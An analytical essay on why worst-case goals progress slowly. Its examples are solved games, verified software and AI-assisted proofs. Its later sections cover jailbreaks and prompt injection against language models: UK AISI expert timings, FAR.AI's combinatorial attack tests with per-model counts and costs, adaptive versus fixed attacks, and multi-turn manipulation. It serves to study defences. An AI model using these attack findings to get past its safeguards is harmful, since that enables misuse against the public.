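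The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, or about 900 core-years. Exploitability ended at 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because someone playing the perfect counter-strategy 12 hours a day for 70 years (about 61 million hands) could not reliably tell the computed strategy's losses from bad luck.

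Bowling and colleagues also measured the programs that came before. Cepheus is the name of their final program, and all amounts are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Year | Lost to Cepheus | Lost to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 27.4 | 298.1 |
| Hyperborean | 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
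| Hyperborean | 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0 | 0.986 |

The worst-case loss halved 8.2 times in seven years, or once every ten months. ImageNet's five-guess error and the error in protein structure prediction each took about 21 months to halve, even in their best years. This is the clearest counterexample to the simple form of the claim, because the problem is precisely stated and covers every opponent, and the opponent sees the strategy first.

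The table is also relevant to the rival explanation, that progress is slow when it is hard to measure. In 2009 Hyperborean got better against a near-perfect opponent but much worse against its worst-case opponent. The developers could not have known, because nobody could compute exploitability, the worst-case loss, for a game of this size until 2011. That loss halved every 2.7 years between 2007 and 2011, then about every five months over the next three years. The objective was still the worst case, but researchers could now see whether an idea had helped, and the 2012 program came from a method that minimised exploitability directly.

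The solution can't be credited to the score alone, because a faster algorithm and a great deal of computing power arrived in the same years. Both the exact score and the solution were possible because the game tree was small enough for a computer to work through completely. Nobody has a way to compute an exact score for robust classification or to solve it.

### Checkers and the lag behind ordinary play

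Checkers has about $5\times10^{20}$ positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced that 18 years of work had produced a strategy that never loses to any opponent, whichever side it plays.

Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers without examining every position. To prove that one side can always draw, they had to consider every move the opponent might make, but find only one good reply to each. In a game with $b$ moves per turn and $d$ turns, this cuts the search in the best case from about $b^d$ positions to $b^{d/2}$. They also worked backwards from the end of the game and stored the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, so the forward search could stop when it reached one of them. The forward search took about $10^{14}$ steps, one for every five million positions in the game.

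These worst-case problems were solved years after their average-case counterparts. In checkers, the same group's program was far better than any human player by 1996, 11 years before the proof. In poker, a program narrowly beat professionals in 2008, and the worst-case solution followed about six years later. Chess programs beat the world champion in 1997, but chess is still unsolved. It has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers. Go has even more positions, and KataGo plays it at a superhuman level but loses to weak opponents that train against it.

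Still, pessimism about such problems has not always been justified. Bowling and colleagues quote two experts who wrote in 1997 that full-scale poker would probably never be solved.

### Programs with proofs

Code that implements a sound cipher can still be insecure. The exploitable mistakes that Claude Mythos Preview found in several major cryptographic libraries were all programming errors. A developer can rule out such errors by proving that a program behaves correctly on every input.

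The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that has full control of the machine. Gerwin Klein and colleagues wrote a formal specification of what the kernel may do in response to each request, and in 2009 they finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows, for every sequence of requests. So no request, however malicious, can crash the kernel or make it write outside its own memory.

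The work took about 20 person-years, including developing tools, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. It also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly. Klein's group later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The hardware assumption became harder to defend in 2018, when researchers revealed that many processors leak secrets through the timing of their operations, which the seL4 specification did not cover.

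CompCert, a C compiler from Xavier Leroy's group in France, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. In 2011 a team at the University of Utah tested a range of compilers on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs overall, but in about six years of processor time they found no wrong output from the parts of CompCert that the proof covers. The few errors they found in CompCert were in parts without a proof. Similarly, an attacker of seL4 or CompCert can target only the assumptions of its proof.

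AI is now reducing the work such proofs take. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating all 1,276 statements in a textbook on software proofs from one proof language into another, with a proof that each translation is faithful. People would have needed an estimated 2.5 person-years to write the proofs. AI models handled 97% of the statements alone, and people spent about two days on the six hardest. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applies AI provers to cryptographic code already in use. A small, separate program checks every proof and rejects the bad ones, so the provers' mistakes do no harm.

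### Theorems about every case

Mathematicians routinely prove claims about every member of a set, often an infinite one. For example, a short calculation shows that each of the infinitely many methods for sorting ten items by comparison, including those nobody has invented yet, must sometimes use at least 22 comparisons. A method that makes $k$ yes-or-no comparisons can tell apart at most $2^k$ orderings. Ten items have 3,628,800 orderings, and $2^{21}$ is only 2,097,152, so 21 comparisons are not always enough.

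Finding such an argument can take a long time for harder statements. Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Computers have confirmed the hypothesis for more than twelve trillion zeros, but infinitely many remain unchecked. In 1914, J. E. Littlewood disproved another old conjecture about primes, which said that a standard formula always overestimates how many there are below a given number. He proved that the conjecture fails infinitely often, although it holds for every number anyone has tried.

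Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, 167 years after it was posed. He found the proof in about six weeks with Claude, the company's model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

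The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that two independent programs checked it, one in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three, so a reader can rely on the result without following the argument. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought the proof was almost certainly correct even though no human understood it yet.

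Such checking works because only a short program, the kernel, has to be trusted. It accepts or rejects each logical step, wherever the proof came from (Freer and Subramanian 2026, *Lean*). Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

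Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that for a 13-by-13 table both formulas have more than six billion terms. A shortcut from school algebra computes the determinant in about a thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Any way of computing it with additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

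A worst-case guarantee for an algorithm is also a universal statement, because it covers every possible input. In a network whose links have weights, a minimum spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point with the smallest total weight. By 1995 researchers had an algorithm that found such a tree in expected time proportional to the number of links, for every network. The expected time was an average over the algorithm's own random choices, so an unlucky run could take longer. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published an algorithm that makes no random choices and whose worst-case time is only very slightly more than proportional to the number of links.

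Algorithms researchers treat worst-case guarantees as normal. For example, *Dynamic Connectivity, Minimum Spanning Tree, and 2-Edge Connectivity* (2026) limits the time each update takes in a network whose links are added and removed. Many earlier methods limited only the average time over a long series of updates.

The two proofs from November 2026 show that some worst-case problems can be solved, though the waits of 167 and 47 years are consistent with the claim that progress on them is slow. In 2026, language models changed the supply of ideas. They are often wrong, but when a reliable, easy-to-run checker rejects every wrong attempt, a searcher that succeeds only occasionally can still produce a statement that holds without exception.

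### What a trained classifier lacks

In some of these successes, people designed the object so that they could analyse it, as with the AES table and mixing step or the code of seL4. In others, somebody found a finite argument that covers every case and that a computer can check with little computation.

| Problem | Do formal rules fix the right answer for every input? | Does a finite argument cover every case? | State of the problem |
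|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | Yes | Only for some kinds of attack | No practical attack since 2001 |
| Checkers | Yes | Yes | Solved in 2007 |
| Limit hold'em | Yes | Yes, to within a tiny loss | Essentially solved in 2015 |
| seL4 | Yes, in a written specification | Yes, under stated assumptions | Proved in 2009 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Proved in 2026 |
| Go | Yes | No | New adversaries still beat KataGo |
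| Robust CIFAR-10 | Only close to labelled photographs | For some photographs | 75% robust accuracy |

A trained network is precisely defined because its parameters are all known, and certificates can cover every permitted change to a particular photograph. But training selects the parameters for low error, not for ease of analysis. Where researchers obtained proofs, the network was small, as with the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, or they had built a function around it that was simpler to analyze, as in randomized smoothing.

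Stating what to prove is a bigger obstacle. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a computer-checked proof establishes only its formal statement, so an expert has to confirm that the statement matches the intended claim. For the Riemann hypothesis, the expert only has to read a few definitions. "Looks like a cat" has no definition to compare the statement with, and writing a correct one in terms of pixels would itself solve image classification.

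Robust CIFAR-10 avoids this difficulty by declaring that the stored label remains right for every change of up to 8/255. A missing definition could still explain slow progress on the benchmark, because a program can satisfy this formal statement without being able to classify new photographs. Suppose a program stored the 10,000 test photographs with their labels and returned the label of whichever stored photograph was closest to its input. It would be useless on any other photograph, but it would score close to 100%, and a proof of its robustness would take a few lines, because photographs from different classes almost always differ somewhere by far more than twice the attacker's allowance.

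The rules of CIFAR-10 forbid this trick, because the classifier must work on photographs it has not seen, and it can only infer the right answers for those from examples. Poker and checkers programs don't have this problem, since the rules of the game determine the result in every position. Robust classification is unusual because it combines a worst-case requirement with a target that nobody can state except through examples.

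### A narrower claim

This suggests revising the claim to say that a worst-case requirement severely slows progress when people know the right answers only through examples, or when no finite, easy-to-check argument covers the permitted inputs. When formal rules determine every answer and such an argument is feasible, progress on a worst-case problem can be as fast as on an average-case one, and on limit hold'em it was faster. Progress on Go is slow because it lacks such an argument, even though its rules determine every answer. Robust classification also lacks such an argument, and people know its right answers only through examples.

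AES is only a loose example of a solved worst-case problem, because it has held for 25 years without a complete argument for its security. The analysis behind it covers some attacks, and a wide security margin has so far protected it against the rest. Designing a scheme for analysis is not enough to make it an example, because HAWK was also built on well-studied mathematics and its key sizes still proved inadequate.

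The weakest part of the revised claim is the phrase "within reach". Before November 2026, nobody could have said whether a finite proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within reach, and most of the evidence that a problem has a manageable argument comes from finding that argument. Unless someone can judge beforehand whether a proof is within reach, the claim explains old results but predicts very little.

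P versus NP, still open in early December 2026, shows how hard that judgement is. Proving that P and NP differ means ruling out every fast algorithm for a whole class of problems. In June, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) conceded that this sounds frightening, but noted that researchers have already ruled out every method for some simpler kinds of computation. The reader still did not expect a proof soon. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that after the November results, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far away.

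## Language models under attack

Developers have a worst-case aim for language models: they want a model never to help anyone make a biological weapon, however that person words the request. But they lack the formal rules and exhaustive arguments that helped researchers solve poker and checkers. No formal rules determine which answers are harmful, and no known argument covers every message a user might send. Jailbreaks, the inputs that get past a model's safeguards, could persist because the task is worst-case or because it is loosely stated.

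### The argument that security has barely improved

Rando and colleagues, who published a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, think adversarial problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than robust classification. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to a photograph makes the classifier mislabel it. To count a jailbreak as a success, someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Researchers at first searched answers for set phrases. They now usually use another language model as the judge, which is circular because that model has no formal definition of harm either.

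Many of the models used to judge attacks count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score and still miss every dangerous answer the judge misses. People who aren't experts also struggle to judge answers, since few can tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

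It is also difficult to define what the attacker may do. Limiting how much an attacker can change the pixels of a photograph makes sense because the right label depends on the picture, and if the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the right label becomes "dog". But a rule that a model must never reveal certain information applies to every input, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker can write. Searching for the worst input is also harder, because an attacker can't change words by tiny amounts the way they can change a pixel's brightness. People often find the best attacks on language models, whereas programs find the strongest attacks on photographs, so a language model's developer has no automatic way to estimate the worst case.

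Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones, but they count this only as average-case progress, and they think rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable. In their view, researchers don't need a formal definition of harm to demonstrate real dangers, but those who want to understand the problem should start with small, formal versions of it, because if they can't solve those, they have little hope of solving the broad one.

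That last inference is open to doubt. In the usual formal problem, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and can try as often as they like, and the classifier has to label every picture correctly. But a company that runs a chatbot can hide its filters, refuse doubtful requests, close accounts and repair faults. In these respects the broad problem is easier for the defender, although it is less precisely stated.

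### Objections and replies

Some researchers see the difficulty as a sign that the field is finally working on real security problems. Rando and colleagues concede that researchers could have set artificial limits on attacks against language models, such as a maximum number of added words, but mostly chose not to.

Others expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than errors on altered photographs. An image classifier has to apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole but never to a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to withhold certain information from everyone. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can be given in many forms, including as answers to individually harmless questions. Some defences monitor a model's internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour. Similar detectors for altered photographs failed, and attackers have got past some of the new ones.

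A more practical objection is that several layers of filters may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test a complicated, secret system. This objection has gained the most support since they first made their argument in early 2025. Anthropic introduced new filters with one of its models that May, and OpenAI followed in July.

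### Vague rules and unlimited attacks

Two of Rando and colleagues' examples help separate the effect of vagueness from that of the adversary. Machine unlearning originally meant removing one training example's influence so completely that nobody could tell the model from one that had never seen the example. That requirement covers every test an attacker might run, yet it can be met exactly, most simply by retraining without the example. For language models, the aim became to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. This version is unsolved because it lacks the original's precise definition. Nobody can list all the text that contributes to such knowledge, and a model that no longer reveals it may still contain it.

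In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. There is often a clear test of whether the attack succeeded, such as whether the model sent an email it should not have. But the attacker can write anything, and none of the 13 leading models in the public competition withstood every attempt. A clear test of success is therefore not enough to make a model secure.

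People can also agree fairly well on what is harmful within a narrow field. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 600 answers to dangerous requests as successful jailbreaks or not. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the answers, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts disagreed more about some of the requests, especially in chemistry and explosives, where a question can have an innocent purpose. So for the most dangerous subjects, the vagueness of "harmful" probably explains less of the difficulty than the attacker's freedom.

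Vagueness may matter more in computer security, because attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its filters caught 94.8% of the dangerous cases in a difficult biology test and 80.6% in a similar test on cyberattacks. The two tests contained different cases, so the gap is only suggestive. OpenAI also made its cyber filters much stricter than before and warned that they would sometimes obstruct legitimate users. Making image classifiers robust to attack similarly worsens their performance in ordinary use.

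### How long an expert needs

The best evidence of improvement comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute, a government body, tests leading models, often with their developers. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But jailbreaks were taking longer to find. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, and over seven hours for another model released six months later.

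The time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months, a 42-fold increase. Robust accuracy on photographs has never improved nearly that fast. The testers were also adaptive adversaries, because they studied the second model's defences and developed a new attack to get past them.

However, the comparison involves only two models and one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. A comparison on less protected subjects might have shown no progress.

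The 10 minutes and the seven hours also measure different kinds of work. For the first model, the testers applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes excludes the time someone else spent discovering it. For the second, they had to invent one. The 42-fold increase therefore exaggerates how much harder it became to invent an attack. But Davies says attackers have developed better methods each time defences improved. If the testers were more skilled by the second test, the seven hours understates how much stronger the defence was. Davies calls time a rough measure and thinks defenders are still a long way from solving the problem.

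Greater capability does not seem to have caused the improvement. Using data from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' resistance to attack with their scores on a hard science test. Test scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). Model size also had only a weak effect in other studies. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in filters and in training against attacks.

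This supports part of the original claim, because average-case ability rose quickly without making models much more secure. But it also suggests that companies can improve security somewhat by spending money on it directly. Robust image classification has received far less such investment, so the rival explanation based on effort could still be partly right.

### What a test with basic attacks can show

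FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models in July 2026. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 known or adapted attack techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The requests covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and kept those that worked on at least half. They put the remaining combinations through a similar test with 24 requests, then tried those that passed on the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set for any one subject.

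| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

Every attack belonged to a known class, and other companies already used defences that worked against it. So a model with dozens of universal jailbreaks in this test is certainly insecure, and its developer could have made it more secure with existing methods. Newer versions were not always more secure. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, down from 10 in its predecessor, but it had at least as many as its predecessor in the other subjects.

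Neither of the two zeros rules out a success rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be some 300,000 working combinations out of 100 million. If 0.3% of all combinations worked against a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time. FAR.AI used the same kind of calculation in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to estimate that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000. That figure is a statistical lower limit on the cost of random search with FAR.AI's tools, so it doesn't show what another method would cost.

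Knowing which techniques usually work greatly helps an attacker. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's choices. The expert hadn't tailored those choices to any particular model, and an attacker who did would presumably do even better.

The automated evaluator also missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people recognised in the hand-labelled sample, and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify as universal, and one that worked on every biology request would score about 67% in that field. The misses may be rarer for the strongest jailbreaks, because complete answers are easier to recognise. The misses also don't explain the difference between the models, since preliminary attacks on earlier Claude and GPT models rarely succeeded.

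The biggest limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out every attack that learns from the model's responses. They fixed the attacks in advance, so the random test is an average-case test over attacks rather than ordinary inputs. Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. It sets a minimum standard, and a model that meets it may still fail against a better attacker.

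### The same models against adaptive attackers

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, but the UK institute got past its safeguards. According to OpenAI, the institute tested them in several rounds before the model's release in July 2026, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. The testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

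Adaptation is probably not the only reason the results differ. While they worked, the institute's testers could see the filters' decisions, the exact policy, and the reasoning of the model that checked for violations. Ordinary attackers can't see any of these. FAR.AI tested the model after its release, when it included repairs prompted by the earlier attacks.

The results for GPT-5.5, the previous model, followed the same pattern. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in it, while the UK institute developed one for cyberattacks in six hours. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

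OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best one it found barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, and the normal model solved 83.6%. With blocking on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after repairs on none. As with KataGo, the repairs stopped the attack they were made for, but testers could still find others.

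In 2025, Google DeepMind compared fixed and adaptive attacks on its Gemini models. Both kinds hid instructions in data that the models read. Several defences greatly reduced the success of fixed attacks but worked much less well once attackers adapted to them. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested later that year failed in the same way.

Many companies still rely on safety tests that are easier than real attacks. Most safety testing uses single prompts, although real attackers keep trying, according to the technology company Cisco. Its May 2026 study found no model completely safe from attackers who continued the conversation after a refusal, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers*.

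In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, more than two halvings, between models released eight weeks apart. That is faster than progress on ImageNet or protein structure prediction at its fastest. But a refusal rate is an average over a set of tests, and it doesn't measure how long a determined attacker would need to find a request that works.

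### From "never" to "not cheaply"

Developers no longer expect to stop every jailbreak. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Let $c(a,f)$ be the expected cost of an attack strategy $a$ until it succeeds against a model $f$, with an infinite cost if it never succeeds. The original aim was for every strategy to have an infinite cost. The new aim is

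$$\min_{a} c(a,f) > B,$$

where $B$ is the largest budget of any attacker the developer is worried about.

This is still a worst-case objective, because every attacker with a budget of $B$ or less has to fail. It is easier to meet than the original, because attackers with more money are allowed to succeed. Cryptographers accept a similar objective for AES, but with a far larger safety margin. The fastest known attack on AES would take trillions of years, while experts have jailbroken a leading model in hours.

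Rando and colleagues' view that worst-case security has barely improved is right by the original standard, which requires that no attack works. The UK institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system by late 2025, and did so again in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The view is too pessimistic if security means that attacks take a lot of effort, because some models have become harder to attack on some subjects, even for adaptive attackers. Measuring effort replaces the original problem with a weaker but still useful one. If some prompt will always get through, as Vassilev tried to prove, making attacks harder may be the best that developers can do.

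The minimum cost of an attack is as hard to measure as robust accuracy, because somebody may always find a cheaper attack than the best one known, and nobody has a proof that rules out every cheap attack. FAR.AI's $14,000 covers only one method of searching. If an expert charged $200 an hour and needed ten hours, the attack would cost $2,000.

An attacker may not have to discover a jailbreak, because whoever finds a universal one can share it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft system for rating jailbreaks that accounts for this. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the system scores ease of discovery separately from ease of deployment, each from zero to three. Two more scores cover how much ability the attacker gains and how widely the jailbreak applies. The gain in ability matters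 most, since a jailbreak that provides nothing new is of little use. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the effort required rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. That is true if a single failure ends the attempt. An attacker with a 90% chance of success at each of 50 steps would complete them all about 0.5% of the time. But if the attacker can repeat a failed step, the 50 steps take about 56 tries on average. The argument therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI detects and bans attackers. It also doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, which works for many requests, so OpenAI concentrates on finding those.

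An attacker can also switch models, so if several are capable enough for the attacker's purpose, the relevant cost is that of jailbreaking the least secure one. In FAR.AI's test, that was $58, regardless of how well Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. Better safeguards on the strongest model help most while no other model can do the same things. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Making jailbreaks expensive may therefore delay misuse by only a few months, though governments and companies could use that time to prepare.
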